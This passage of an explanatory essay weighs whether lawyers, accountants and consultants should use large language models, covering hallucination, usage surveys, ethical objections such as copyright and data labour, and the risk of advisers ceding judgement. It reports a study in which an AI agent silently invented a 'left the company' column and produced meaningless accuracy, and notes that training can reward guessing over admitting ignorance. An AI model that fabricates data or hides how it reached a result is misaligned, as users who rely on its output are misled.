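# Should professionals use large language models for expert consulting work? The ethical objection, the augmentation argument and the evidence on net productivity

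## What does an expert adviser sell, and where do language models enter the work?

Expert consulting work is advice or analysis sold to a client who relies on the seller's judgement. Management consultants, lawyers, accountants and tax advisers do it, as do expert witnesses who explain technical matters to a court. Until recently, advisers and their junior staff did the reading, arithmetic and writing themselves. Large language models (LLMs, or "models") are programs that generate written answers to written requests. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, many advisers have passed part of their work to these models, though professionals disagree about whether they should.

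Clients who pay for expert advice usually buy several things at once. They buy information, such as the current tariff or a court's ruling last year, along with analysis and nearly always a finished document that they can show to a board or a bank. They also buy judgement about their own case, which may differ from the textbook case in ways that only someone who asked the right questions would know. Finally, they pay for someone to be accountable for the advice, who can lose a lawsuit or a licence over it.

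Advisers put most weight on judgement. Umesh (2026), in *AI gives chartered accountants more time for strategic work, study finds*, reports an Ipsos survey for Chartered Accountants Worldwide, a group of professional institutes. Asked where they add most value, 56% of respondents named turning data into business decisions and 53% named strategic advice. emlyon (2026), a French business school that surveyed consultants, says their value lies in judgement, context, client trust and the ability to decide under uncertainty. An executive at the accounting technology firm CPA.com, quoted in Accounting Today's *Tax research AI usage doubles, more considering alternative billing*, says clients pay for "the sum of experiences over your career". These claims should be treated with some caution because they come from sellers and a school that trains them. There is stronger evidence that advisers provide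 responsibility, because professional bodies require it. The D.C. Bar, which regulates lawyers in Washington, holds the lawyer responsible for reviewing and verifying the final output however the work was done.

### Why the client has to trust the adviser

Expert advice is what economists call a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot fully judge even after receiving it. A shopper, by contrast, can inspect a chair before paying for it, and a diner can judge a meal after eating it. Suppose a consultancy tells a manufacturer to stay out of a foreign market. The manufacturer stays out and never learns what would have happened. If the consultancy had instead recommended entering and the manufacturer had lost money, the cause might have been bad advice, a weak sales manager or the exchange rate.

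The seller of a credence good often diagnoses the problem and then sells the remedy, so the seller can sell more than the client needs, do less than the client needs, or charge for work that nobody did. If buyers expected all sellers to behave this way, many would refuse to buy. Real markets do better. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), an experimental study of such markets, attributes this partly to experts who are more honest than narrow self-interest would predict, and partly to consumers who trust them despite the incentives. Liability rules are the only institution that reliably keeps these markets active, though enforcement is patchy.

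Clients often cannot judge expert advice, so they rely on licences, codes of conduct, insurance and the firm's name on the report. Language models put a new strain on this arrangement because a client who cannot judge the advice usually cannot tell how much of it came from a model or whether anyone checked it.

### What a model and an agent do

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers feed it text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjust the numbers to improve its predictions of the next token. Later they train it on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its answers, and problems with checkable solutions. When a user types a request, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software adds one of the likely tokens to the text and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a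 time.

For a passage of *n* tokens the model's probability is

P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁),

where each factor is the chance of a token given everything before it. No factor in that product stands for truth. True statements are often the likely ones, since the training text repeats them and the later training favours them, and that is how models get so much right.

The way language models generate text also leads to hallucinations, in which a model presents a false statement or invented source as fact. The risk is greatest when a fact appeared once or never in the training text, but thousands of statements in the same form did. Court citations, for example, all consist of two names, a volume, a page and a year, so a model can produce a correctly formatted citation to a case that does not exist. Training can encourage hallucination if raters and tests give credit for a lucky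 guess and none for "I don't know", because guessing then earns a higher score on average, as it does in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

Many products now let the model search the web or a firm's files and read the documents it finds before it answers. This reduces invented sources, but the model can still cite a real document for a claim that the document does not support, which is harder to spot. emlyon's *Consulting Barometer* (2026), the full report of the school's survey, warns that consultants now face small inaccuracies in fluent prose more than crude inventions.

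An agent is a model set up to carry out a task of many steps itself, using files, software and the web. The model proposes an action, such as opening a spreadsheet, and the software around it performs the action and returns the result. This repeats until the task is done. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues point out that long tasks of this kind give the user fewer chances to step in. The opening instructions and the final check therefore matter more. A wrong figure in step two can pass through every later step before a person sees it.

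### One engagement, from scoping to recommendation

Take a Danish maker of heat pumps that asks a consultancy whether to enter the Polish market. (The company and its figures are invented for illustration.)

The work starts with scoping, in which the client and consultant agree on the question, the deadline and the decision that the study should inform. A model can summarise the client's annual reports and draft the proposal, but it will not pick up what comes out in informal conversation, for example that the chairman has already promised a cousin the distribution contract.

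Desk research comes next, covering competitors, building rules, subsidies and import costs. A model can do in minutes the searching and summarising that used to take a junior consultant days. It may also present a subsidy scheme that closed last year as current, or cite a market study that does not exist. The consultants then interview installers and wholesalers, and a model transcribes and condenses the conversations. Joe O'Mahoney, a professor of consulting interviewed in *AI tips for consultants* (Wylie, 2025), recommends automatic notetakers for independent consultants, along with chatbots for data analysis, proposals and emails. Zoe Webster, an AI consultant, adds in the same article that someone who was in the room must check the summary.

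Then somebody has to size the market. Say Poland has 6 million suitable houses, 5% of owners replace their heating each year, 20% of those choose a heat pump, the client could win 5% of these buyers, and a unit sells for €8,000:

6,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.05 × €8,000 = €24 million a year.

A model can build the spreadsheet and test a hundred variations of it, but the result depends on the share of buyers the client could win. If that share is only 2%, sales drop to €9.6 million and the factory may no longer pay. The figure isn't in any database, so the consultant has to estimate it from what the installers said, how they said it, and their own knowledge of the client's sales force.

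After the analysis, the adviser prepares the document. A model can propose the order of the argument, write the slides and polish the wording. It can also critique the draft by checking for figures that disagree between slides or writing the objections a sceptical board member might raise. Finally, the adviser recommends whether to enter, find a partner or stay away, and a model will also generate a recommendation with reasons on request.

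The *Consulting Barometer* shows where along this route consultants use AI. Each percentage is the share of consultants in that grade who regularly use it for that activity.

| Activity | Juniors | Seniors | Managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk research | 41% | 54% | 57% |
| Analysis and modelling | 26% | 35% | 20% |
| Storyline and slides | 59% | 46% | 35% |
| Emails and proposals | 59% | 58% | 37% |
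| Meetings and workshops | 41% | 31% | 33% |

emlyon makes a good deal of the first row, in which managers do with AI the research they once gave to juniors. The sample is too small to carry that. It has 109 people in three grades, and if the grades were equal in size, two of them would have to differ by about 23 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The gap on desk research is 16. Only the gap between juniors and managers on slides is wide enough, and only just. The low figures for analysis and modelling in every grade are probably the more useful finding: when these consultants answered, between October 2025 and January 2026, models had entered the writing further than the arithmetic.

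How much work the adviser hands over to a model matters more to the client than the stage at which it is used. If the model only edits, the adviser has already decided what the document claims and can check the edits by comparing two versions. If the model writes the draft, it also selects and orders the facts, so the adviser has to verify what is there and look for what is missing. If the model makes the decision, the adviser passes on its output as the conclusion. In Wylie's article, Webster similarly distinguishes polishing a report from assessing a client's risk.

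In practice, the stages of consulting work overlap. If a model condenses forty interviews into two pages and omits the two installers who warned about a competitor's service network, it has shaped the recommendation without anyone deciding that it should. Among the consultants in emlyon's study, 37% had seen no notable change in how their teams make decisions, while 19% described relying explicitly on AI's suggestions.

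### How many professionals use models, and for what

Most surveys ask about "AI", which can include older software, so they overstate the use of language models by an unknown amount. Many also come from companies that sell AI tools, but the best survey of accountants does not. According to Business Quarter's *Accountants embrace AI as training lags* (2026), Ipsos surveyed 2,925 members and students of 12 accountancy institutes for Chartered Accountants Worldwide between June and September 2026. Of the 2,334 working accountants who answered the question, 83% used AI at least weekly and 41% daily. Coverage of the survey gives less detail about tasks, but the same body's earlier study, *A profession poised for AI transformation demands upskilling and leadership*, lists general productivity (40%), data entry (24%) and client services (17%) as uses among younger accountants.

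The evidence for consultants is thinner. In emlyon's survey, 72% used AI every day and another 25% every week, but 98% of respondents worked in France, and the school concedes that people interested in AI were more likely to answer. *Just one-in-ten consultants always using AI in their work*, an article on the trade site Consultancy.uk, reports a 2024 survey of 500 consultants in the UK and Europe in which 79% used AI at least sometimes. The two surveys' questions differ too much to measure growth in use. Checking has lagged behind use. In emlyon's survey, 83% of consultants worked in a firm with a written AI policy, but only 18% in a team with enforced standards for verifying AI output. Firms have already delivered reports with fabricated citations.

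Lawyers have the most surveys and the widest spread of answers:

- Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) has the highest figure, from a survey to which Bloomberg Law (2026) counts 760 responses.
- Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) has 70% of law-firm attorneys using AI at least weekly, in a survey of 506 attorneys, 395 of them at firms.
- LawNext (2026) reports nearly seven in ten using generative AI for work, among more than 1,300 legal professionals whom the software company 8am surveyed.
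- The State Bar of Texas (2026) has 62%, up from 30% in 2024, though its announcement omits the number of respondents.
- Mach (2026), in *New survey finds just over half of lawyers who graduated in 2022*, covers law school alumni, of whom slightly more than half use AI regularly at work.

Bloomberg Law, 8am and LexisNexis, which owns Law360, all sell software to lawyers. The two lowest figures come from a bar association and an alumni survey. It is safe to say that most lawyers use language models, but "more than four in five" may be too high.

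Legal professionals use AI mainly to find, condense and write text. In a LexisNexis survey of 543 legal professionals, reported by Today's Wills and Probate, 69% used AI for legal research, 62% for summarising documents and 53% for drafting. Research was also the most common use in Texas, although it is the task in which an invented case does the most damage.

In Law360's survey, the share of firm attorneys using AI three or more times a week rose from 27% to 47% in a year, while the share of those frequent users who felt positive about it fell from 73% to 51%. Part of that fall may reflect less willing attorneys joining the group, since frequent users who felt positive still grew from about 20% to 24% of all firm attorneys.

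### Three disputes

One dispute is whether it is ethical for advisers to use language models at all, given how companies built the models and what advisers owe their clients. Among Texas attorneys who choose not to use AI, 59% gave ethical concerns as a reason, the most common answer.

Another question is whether a model adds to expertise or merely substitutes for it. In the Ipsos survey, 85% of accountants said AI was enhancing their work, but they were judging their own work, and sellers can also misjudge a service that clients struggle to judge.

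The last question is whether AI makes professionals more productive overall. In emlyon's survey, 65% of consultants rated AI's effect on their productivity at 4 or 5 out of 5. Bloomberg Law's analysts studied a larger sample, made up of lawyers, and concluded that AI was "not an efficiency bombshell". Neither result settles much, because consultants notice an hour saved on a draft more readily than an error that surfaces in the client's accounts a year later.

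## Is it wrong to use a tool because of how it was made and who profits?

Some professionals refuse to use language models even for tasks that the models do well. They object to how the companies that build the models got the training text, how they treat the people who prepare it, and how they use their money and influence.

The computer scientist William Bowman, in *Against Vibes Part 2*, agrees that something is wrong. He complains, though, that people who argue about it rarely state the ethical principles they start from, which makes their arguments hard to judge. With its premises written out, the objection runs like this:

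1. Making and selling these models wrongs people.
2. Paying for the models, or promoting them, supports that wrong.
3. Nobody should support a wrong that they can avoid supporting at reasonable cost.

If all three are true, an adviser who can reasonably do without models should neither pay for them nor recommend them.

### Four people who refuse

Language professionals keep hearing that they must adapt to these tools or become irrelevant. In *An ethical case against LLMs*, a 2025 conference talk, Kyle Wohlmut, who has translated legal and literary texts since 1999, made a principled case to translators and editors for refusing them. According to Mary Savage's account for MET, the association that hosted the talk, he holds that AI has no ethical use because the products are unethical by design, and so is their output. He also told his audience that refusing serves clients better and that some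 who had switched to AI were already coming back.

In *Why I don't use AI*, Andy Balaam (2025) gave fellow programmers four reasons: environmental damage, exploited workers, biased and dangerously wrong results, and unfair use of people's creative work. Only the objection about results would no longer apply if the models became reliable. In *A professor's principled refusal to use LLMs*, Brent Yorgey told his students that he will not use models "in any form, for any purpose". He refuses to contribute to systems that rely on exploited labour and waste scarce resources, and he doubts that using a model helps people flourish just because the model is good at a task.

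In the March 2026 essay *Why I don't use generative AI*, an academic programmer writes that as more colleagues talk about using models, the holdouts start to feel that they should join in. The writer does not want to add to this "mass effect". Disclosing the use doesn't help, because it also works as an endorsement, and nobody can attach a treatise on responsible use to every disclosure. Advisers probably also face this pressure through price, because a firm that drafts faster can bid lower, and its rivals then have to explain their fees.

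### Five alleged wrongs

Developers trained the leading models on books, journalism, code and websites, mostly without asking. Balaam says this broke bargains that had been working. Site owners let search engines index their pages in return for visitors, and open-source programmers let others reuse their code in exchange for credit and compliance with a licence.

*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reported on 5 November that US courts had not settled whether developers may train models on copyrighted work. The cases depend on fair use, the US copyright doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Two federal judges in California ruled in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge accepted training on books as fair use but not the company's library of pirated copies. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the writers who sued lost because the evidence they brought was insufficient.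 Both judges limited their rulings to the facts before them, according to *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic later settled over the piracy of more than 500,000 books for $1.5 billion (Finlay, 2025, *Ask an ethicist*), or roughly $3,000 a book.

The first US appeal ruling on whether training AI on copyrighted material is infringement went against the developer, in a case about a research tool for lawyers. Ross Intelligence, a startup that has since closed, built a search tool that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions, as TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) describes. Ross developed it with material derived from the headnotes in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, which are short summaries of the legal points in a judgment, written by Westlaw's editors.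 The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held on 29 September 2026 that this was infringement, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The judges stressed that they were not deciding a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers still expect to test the reasoning in such cases, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports. Kevin Madigan, who writes for a rights-holders' group, thinks that generative AI companies should be nervous, in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026).

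The law won't settle the ethical question. Bowman thinks copyright itself does significant harm and doubts that training on books has cost publishers much. *Can I ethically use LLMs?* (2025), by an undecided programmer, points out that search engines also copy pages without asking, and most people accept them. On that view, training on public text is probably fine if authors can opt out, but it becomes a problem when a company uses the model to replace them. Using pirated books is hard to defend on any of these views, while training on lawfully obtained text remains disputed.

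**Data labour.** Developers pay people to rate answers and to label violent or abusive text so that models learn to avoid it. Balaam reports that workers in Kenya earned $1.32 to $2 an hour for this and that the material traumatised many such workers. Those figures come from press reports on a contractor's work for OpenAI in 2021 and 2022, so they are weak evidence of pay today. Developers also hire lawyers, doctors and consultants to grade answers at professional rates. In *Large Language Models and Labor*, Peter Mawhorter (2025) argues that chatbot companies like users to think they are dealing only with a computer. He says ordinary software also has people behind it, but they overwhelmingly chose the work and often earn good money.

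Hardly anyone defends the Kenyan wages, and the remedy is cheap. Raising 10,000 raters from $2 to $4 an hour for a full working year would cost

10,000 × $2 × 2,000 hours = $40 million,

which a company with revenue in the tens of billions would barely notice. That makes the conduct harder to excuse. It also makes it a weak reason to reject models as such, since a company could fix it tomorrow and still sell the same product.

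Balaam reports that data centres' energy use barely rose between 2010 and 2020, then climbed sharply, and is forecast to double by 2030. In Ireland, data centres use almost a fifth of the electricity supply. He also cites a study that found that the electricity used by US data centres is 48% more carbon-intensive than average.

One adviser's share looks very different. *Can I ethically use LLMs?* has a figure of 1,287 megawatt-hours for training GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. Suppose that training a current model takes a thousand times as much, and divide it among the billion people who use ChatGPT's app each month, a number that comes from TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026):

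1,287,000 MWh ÷ 1,000,000,000 = about 1.3 kWh each.

A small desktop computer running at full power uses that much in 20 hours. Answering requests adds to the total, especially when agents work for hours, but one professional's use is still small compared with a single flight. The harm is concentrated near the data centres, where residents compete with them for water and power and breathe fumes from gas turbines. For this reason *On AI and Ministry*, an essay on AI use by clergy, favours regulation, litigation and organising over abstinence. Bowman adds that using electricity is not harmful in itself, so the objection weakens as renewables spread. For now, gas plants meet much of the new demand because they are the fastest to build.

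**Lost jobs.** The evidence is thinnest here. TechSpot mentions tens of thousands of job losses, but also people who now say those losses never happened. Balaam and Bowman both suspect that executives use AI as an excuse for cuts they would have made anyway. If so, the layoffs are no reason to avoid the models. Internationally comparable figures on how businesses use AI are still scarce, according to NBER's *The Digest* (2026). New technology has put people out of work before, as containers did to dockworkers. *Can I ethically use LLMs?* argues that the wrong lies in failing to help people who lose their jobs, and an adviser doesn't help them by giving up a chatbot.

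Bowman takes only the complaint about power and risk seriously. He argues that few companies can afford to build and run the best models, and that they use that position to shift power from workers to owners, build data centres regardless of local shortages and push AI into products whose users never asked for it.

Other critics point to politics and war. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Donald Trump, and $25 million to a group that campaigns against AI rules, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). The money was Brockman's own, so a subscriber supports those causes only indirectly. OpenAI itself announced an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026. Campaigners also fear the technology that subscriptions help fund. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called on Americans to walk out on 20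 October 2026, with a nurses' union and the consumer group Public Citizen among its partners. People disagree widely about how dangerous future systems will be, but much less about whether a handful of executives now make decisions about them that affect everyone.

### Does one subscription support any of this?

OpenAI had about 50 million subscribers in June 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026), so one cancellation reduces that number by about one fifty-millionth. Bowman makes the stronger claim that the companies would keep their power even if everyone on earth boycotted them. He says that investors and lenders sustain the industry and that many subscriptions lose money.

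That was always an overstatement, and it is more of one now. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in late 2025, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*. A year later it was about $50 billion, as Fortune reported in December 2026 in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*. Investors put in money because they expect such revenue to grow. Bowman partly concedes the point in an addendum, calling it "pretty compelling" that usage statistics may attract further investment. *Why I don't use generative AI* relies on the same mechanism, in which companies count every token, paid for or not, as evidence that people want the product.

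People who believe that small acts count have a standard reply to "my subscription changes nothing", and it uses expected values. Suppose that a company scraps one planned server hall for every 100,000 subscribers it loses. Someone who cancels has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the customer who tips the decision, and the decision removes 100,000 subscribers' worth of harm:

(1 / 100,000) × 100,000 = 1 subscriber's worth.

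On average, then, each person who leaves prevents their own share of the harm. The philosopher Shelly Kagan made this argument in 2011 about people who buy chickens. Mark Budolfson, also a philosopher, replied that real supply chains have slack, so the chance that one buyer changes a supplier's decision can be far lower than the calculation assumes. AI companies have plenty of slack. If computing power is short, the capacity that one customer frees goes to the next customer or to training a new model. A commenter on the forum post *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* added that a company may save money when a free user leaves. The energy calculation also suggests that one subscriber's share of the harm is modest, even if leaving prevents all of it.

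Others reject this arithmetic. Christopher Kutz argued in his book *Complicity* (2000) that people answer for what a group does when they intentionally take part in it, whether or not their part changed the result. His main example is the crews who bombed Dresden, where no single plane made a noticeable difference. Yorgey's refusal to "participate in or contribute to" such systems has this form. But it is hard to decide who counts as taking part. A bomber crew shares the aim of the raid, but a lawyer who pays $20 a month to summarise contracts doesn't want anyone to underpay Kenyan raters. If buying were enough, coffee and phones would make nearly everyone a participant. *Why I don't use generative AI* acknowledges this problem in a footnote about chocolate, coffee and cod, but doesn't try to explain the difference. In TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?*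 (2026), the pollster Cyrus Beschloss makes a similar charge against critics of AI who still use it. This shows that the critics are inconsistent, which is common, but not that their premises are false.

Advisers have more influence than ordinary customers because they recommend products to others. A consultant's own subscription at $20 a month brings the supplier $240 a year. If the same consultant persuades a client to buy it for 10,000 employees, the supplier gets $2.4 million a year. This fits Bowman's conclusion that there is no general duty to avoid models, but there is a duty to deny the industry power. He counts uncritical promotion and help with wide deployment as ways of giving it power. On that reasoning, a translator who checks spelling with a chatbot bears little responsibility compared with a consultancy that sells AI roll-outs without examining the supplier.

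### Boycotts, rival suppliers and open-weight models

The largest organised boycott, QuitGPT, began in early 2026 and targets only OpenAI. Many organisers acted because of Brockman's donations, and others because the US immigration agency screens résumés with a system that runs on an OpenAI model, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, which reported 17,000 pledges. By 17 February the organisers claimed more than 700,000 participants and promised to continue until OpenAI's leaders stop funding Trump, the Republican Party and the technology industry's political funds (Financial News, 2026). They claimed 1.5 million participants by 2 March (Farrant, 2026, *'Cancel ChatGPT'*) and four million in June (Caswell, 2026, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*).

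These totals include people who only shared a message or signed up, so nobody knows how many cancelled. App data are firmer. The research firm Sensor Tower found that ChatGPT uninstalls jumped about 295% in a day after the Pentagon announcement, and Futurism reports that they were 413% higher in March than a year earlier. After Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, its chatbot Claude passed ChatGPT in US downloads for the first time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

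ChatGPT still reached a billion monthly app users by June, 62% more than a year before. The Algorithmic Bridge estimated that with 10 million cancellations, mostly by free users, OpenAI would lose 500,000 subscriptions and $10 million a month. It put this at 0.33% of OpenAI's $30 billion revenue target, but a full year's loss would be $120 million, which is 0.4% of the target and about 0.24% of the $50 billion rate.

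According to the campaign Resist and Unsubscribe, QuitGPT's organisers believe that successful boycotts have been "narrow and easy". Leaving ChatGPT is easy. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) describes Harvard research showing that consumers increasingly regard the main chatbots as close substitutes. But people who switch send their money to a rival, and the rivals are open to similar objections. QuitGPT recommends Gemini and Claude. Google, which makes Gemini, has signed a Pentagon deal too. Anthropic, which makes Claude, paid a settlement over the pirated books, and the US National Security Agency reportedly uses one of its models for offensive hacking. Switching can therefore make sense as a protest against one company's conduct, but it does little for someone who objects to how the whole industry gets its data.

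The developer of an open-weight model publishes the billions of adjustable numbers that make it up, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. An adviser who does so pays the developer nothing, sends it no usage data and needs no data centre to get an answer. The remaining objections concern how the model was made, because most such models also learned from unlicensed text and their developers decided what to include. Bowman has no qualms about local models, though he found the ones he tried "little more than toys". That drawback has shrunk, as the best open-weight models now trail the leading commercial ones by months. *Why I don't use generative AI* objects to machine writing itself, because the text has no author whose intentions a reader could work out, so its objection would probably apply even to a free model trained with everyone's consent.

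### Whose cost is "reasonable"?

People who refuse to use these tools usually consider what they themselves would lose, and for most people that is little. *What is Generative AI Worth?*, a Stanford working paper, reports the payment US adults said they would accept to give up chatbots for a month. In March 2026 the median was $11.40 and the mean $124.50, so a minority value the tools very highly. Professionals who use them daily are probably in that minority.

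A consultant's refusal to use a model can also cost the client money, even if the client does not share the objection. Suppose the consultants in the invented heat-pump study charge €100 an hour and spend forty hours on desk research that a model could have done in minutes. Their refusal adds about €4,000 to the client's bill. Wohlmut denies that refusal conflicts with the client's interests, because he thinks it serves clients better. He may be right about literary translation, where a client pays for one person's prose. His claim is much less plausible for a list of Polish building rules, although the adviser still owes the client their own judgement on what the rules imply.

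An adviser may still refuse to use a language model on grounds of conscience. Professions already allow moral refusal. The American Bar Association's model rules, for example, let a lawyer withdraw from a case when the client insists on action that the lawyer finds repugnant. Refusing to use the tool is fair if the client learns of it before signing and can hire someone else, or if the adviser does not bill for the extra hours.

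Employees have less freedom to refuse, because a firm that requires the tools can fire them for it, and few people would consider losing a job a reasonable sacrifice. They can still argue inside the firm for a better supplier, or ask for work that doesn't need a model. The choice is hardest for legal-aid lawyers, because their clients usually cannot go elsewhere and an hour saved on one client's file can go to another's.

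## Does an adviser who relies on a model fail the client?

Some professionals would refuse to use a language model even if its developer had paid every author, treated its raters well and run its data centres on wind power, because they think an adviser who hands over the thinking has not done the job. Burns the Attorney tells prospective clients in *Real, Human Lawyering* that "the whole point of lawyering is to think", and regards lawyers' use of AI to do their jobs as malpractice.

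Peter Winders, general counsel of the US law firm Carlton Fields, has made the fullest case that relying on a model fails the client. His firm bars generative AI from legal research and written advocacy, and in March 2026 he explained why in *Why Our Firm Still Prohibits Generative AI for Legal Research*. Much of his article concerns invented cases, but his deeper argument would apply even to a model that never invented anything. He holds that the client pays for a particular person's judgement, that an adviser who skips the research never comes to understand the problem, that nobody can trust a model as they would an honest colleague, and that people tend to believe what they hear first. Other critics add that a model is not accountable to anyone for its mistakes.

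### A particular person's judgement

Winders points out that business clients employ very clever people themselves. They take a lawyer the problems those people could not solve, and if they only wanted "an answer", they could ask a chatbot. Karthik Balisagar, who testifies in commercial disputes about what a company would have earned if the other side had kept its contract, makes a similar point in *On the Future of the Valuation and Damages Expert* (2026). He argues that clients pay him to choose between several plausible methods on incomplete information, and to defend that choice under cross-examination. He thinks models have the theory from their training data but lack the practical knowledge that comes from years of using it.

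In National Magazine's *When the robot does the research*, a Canadian lawyer describes clients who paste legal advice into ChatGPT and come back with a list of issues the lawyer supposedly missed. Often the lawyer had already considered those issues and dropped them as irrelevant. The lawyer's work was to rank and discard issues based on the client's bargaining position, timing and commercial situation.

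The lawyer adds that no algorithm can yet weigh such things. That is doubtful, because a model can take the client's bargaining position into account if it is given that information. But it cannot use what nobody typed in, such as the heat-pump chairman's promise to a cousin.

The best reply is that advisers have never done all the work themselves. Balisagar describes how analysts and associates do much of the early work on a damages report, directors review it, and the expert who will testify takes ownership of the result. The client gets the expert's judgement applied to other people's work. So the claim supports a narrower demand, that the named person make the choices that call for judgement. In the heat-pump study, that person would have to decide what share of buyers the client could win, but would not have to handle the interview transcripts personally.

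Courts hold expert witnesses to roughly this standard. Expert evidence in England must be the expert's own independent product, and in *AI* the law firm Kennedys advises experts to check a model's output as they would any other source. The Academy of Experts, a professional body, issued *Guidance for Expert Witnesses on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). According to the law firm MFMac's summary (2026), it says experts cannot outsource their judgement or reasoning to a tool. The guidance sorts uses of the tools into low-risk, high-risk and prohibited rather than banning them all, according to New Law Journal's *Experts warned—AI use must be transparent* (2026).

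HKA, a consultancy that supplies expert witnesses, no longer rejects language models, but it still insists that experts supervise the work and form the opinion. In *Exploring the use of ChatGPT by Damages Experts* (2023), it said it had never used ChatGPT in its work and had "no intention of doing so", partly because experts must declare that their opinions are their own. By March 2025 it was testing a platform that uses language models to search case documents (*Unleashing the AI Expert Superpower in Dispute Resolution*, 2025). In 2026 it hired a data scientist to support "enterprise AI deployment" (*Welcome to our new colleagues*, 2026). Its partner Darren Mullins now promotes AI-assisted investigations. In *Reimagining Investigations*, he describes an event where teams from six firms had 45 minutes to question 14,000 documents about the UK Post Office scandal.

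### What research does for the researcher

Winders is most persuasive on what lawyers learn while doing research. Before language models, a lawyer new to an area would start with a treatise or legal encyclopedia. A dispute about a broker might also require reading about the law of agency, on which the law of brokers rests. The lawyer then went through every version of the facts and worked out reasons why the client should win, and only then searched for cases. The lawyer kept unhelpful cases in a separate pile because the other side might raise them. Sometimes the research showed that a fact that had looked trivial was important.

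A lawyer who begins with a model's answer gets the list of cases without this education. Winders expects such a lawyer to struggle when a judge asks about fundamentals. Removing fake citations does not help, since the brief can still miss the best argument. He concludes that proper verification means redoing the research from scratch, which also affects how much time the tools save.

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, tested something close to this. They gave 20 professionals at a large technology company an AI agent and half an hour to complete a task from a data-science hiring test. The task was to build a statistical model that predicts which employees will leave, but the data did not record who had left, as the instructions pointed out. If a user pasted in the task, the agent made up a "left the company" column from other columns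 and then used those same columns to predict it. The resulting accuracy of about 90% or more was meaningless because the model was only recovering the rule the agent had used to make up the column. Of the 15 participants who submitted a trained model, 11 had this flaw in their work.

The researchers then checked whether participants could explain what they had built. The seven who understood their work best had completed an average of 30% of the required notebook, compared with 76% for the eleven who understood it least. Two others had not got far enough to be scored. Two designers completed everything and scored zero on understanding. Participants with data-science expertise scored 51% on understanding, compared with 22% for novices, but three of the eight experts also scored zero. Expertise helped only those who applied it to the task. One expert handed the work to three subagents and ran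 out of time before reading the result.

The study is small, and it gave participants half an hour for a test that allowed several days in real hiring. With that much time, the careful participants might have both understood the work and finished it. Participants also chose how much to delegate, so curious people may have both delegated less and learned more. The finding gives clients a good reason not to treat a finished document as evidence that its author understands it, but it is weaker evidence that using a model causes the lack of understanding.

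Defenders of the tools reply that every generation of professionals has handed over some of its work, and that accounting remained a profession after the calculator arrived. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of students' mathematics, however, distinguishes two ways of handing work over. In cognitive offloading, people give a tool a narrow task, such as arithmetic, and keep control of how to solve the problem. In cognitive surrender, a term from the researchers Shaw and Nave, they adopt the tool's answer as their own with hardly any scrutiny.

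*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three experiments that Shaw and Nave ran with 1,372 people. Participants answered reasoning questions and could consult an AI assistant whose accuracy the researchers varied. Good advice raised their scores, but faulty advice pushed scores below those of people who had no assistant. Consulting the assistant raised participants' confidence even when it led them to a wrong answer.

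The same model can replace an adviser's reasoning or support it, depending on how the adviser uses it. A lawyer who asks "Do we have a claim?" and copies the reply has delegated the reasoning. One who asks for cases on a point, reads them and looks for others is doing roughly what lawyers have long done with legal databases. Winders doubts that many lawyers will keep up this discipline once they have a plausible summary. The worry is fair and calls for stricter working habits, but it does not prove that nobody can keep them.

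### Supervising a junior and supervising a model

Supporters often compare models with junior staff. EDRM's article *The Future Is Now* (2025) urges trial lawyers and judges to adopt generative AI and to verify its output as they have always verified the work of paralegals and young associates. Balisagar rejects the comparison. He argues that an expert can question an associate and correct the work, and so make it the expert's own, whereas a machine cannot explain its reasoning or take responsibility.

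He overstates the first part. Users can question a model, and it will correct a spreadsheet or give reasons for a figure. But those reasons are also generated text and may not describe how the model arrived at the figure. A junior can usually remember which installers they rang and which file they never opened. Carlton Fields' *For Now, Generative AI Is Risky for Class Action Counsel* quotes Winders' complaint that lawyers cannot determine what the tool saw, missed or misunderstood. Agents that log the files they open have narrowed this gap, though the log does not show how the model interpreted each file.

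A junior's weak work also tends to look weak. In *The Damages Expert's New Blind Spot?* (2026), Balisagar recalls that thin sections and missing citations used to tell a senior expert where to look. A model writes with the same polish whether it has covered the subject or barely touched it. He illustrates this with a cancelled ten-year oil and gas contract, in which a few dollars' difference in the assumed price per barrel could move the claim by several hundred million dollars. He asked a model which long-run prices to use:

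- The model's first answer was competent and named the main forecasters, including the International Energy Agency.
- When he asked for criticisms of those forecasters, it brought up the agency's poor record on how quickly renewable energy would spread.
- A question about forecasters who had beaten the consensus produced noticeably less.
- When he asked about other ways to handle uncertain prices, it offered methods that the standard approach leaves out.

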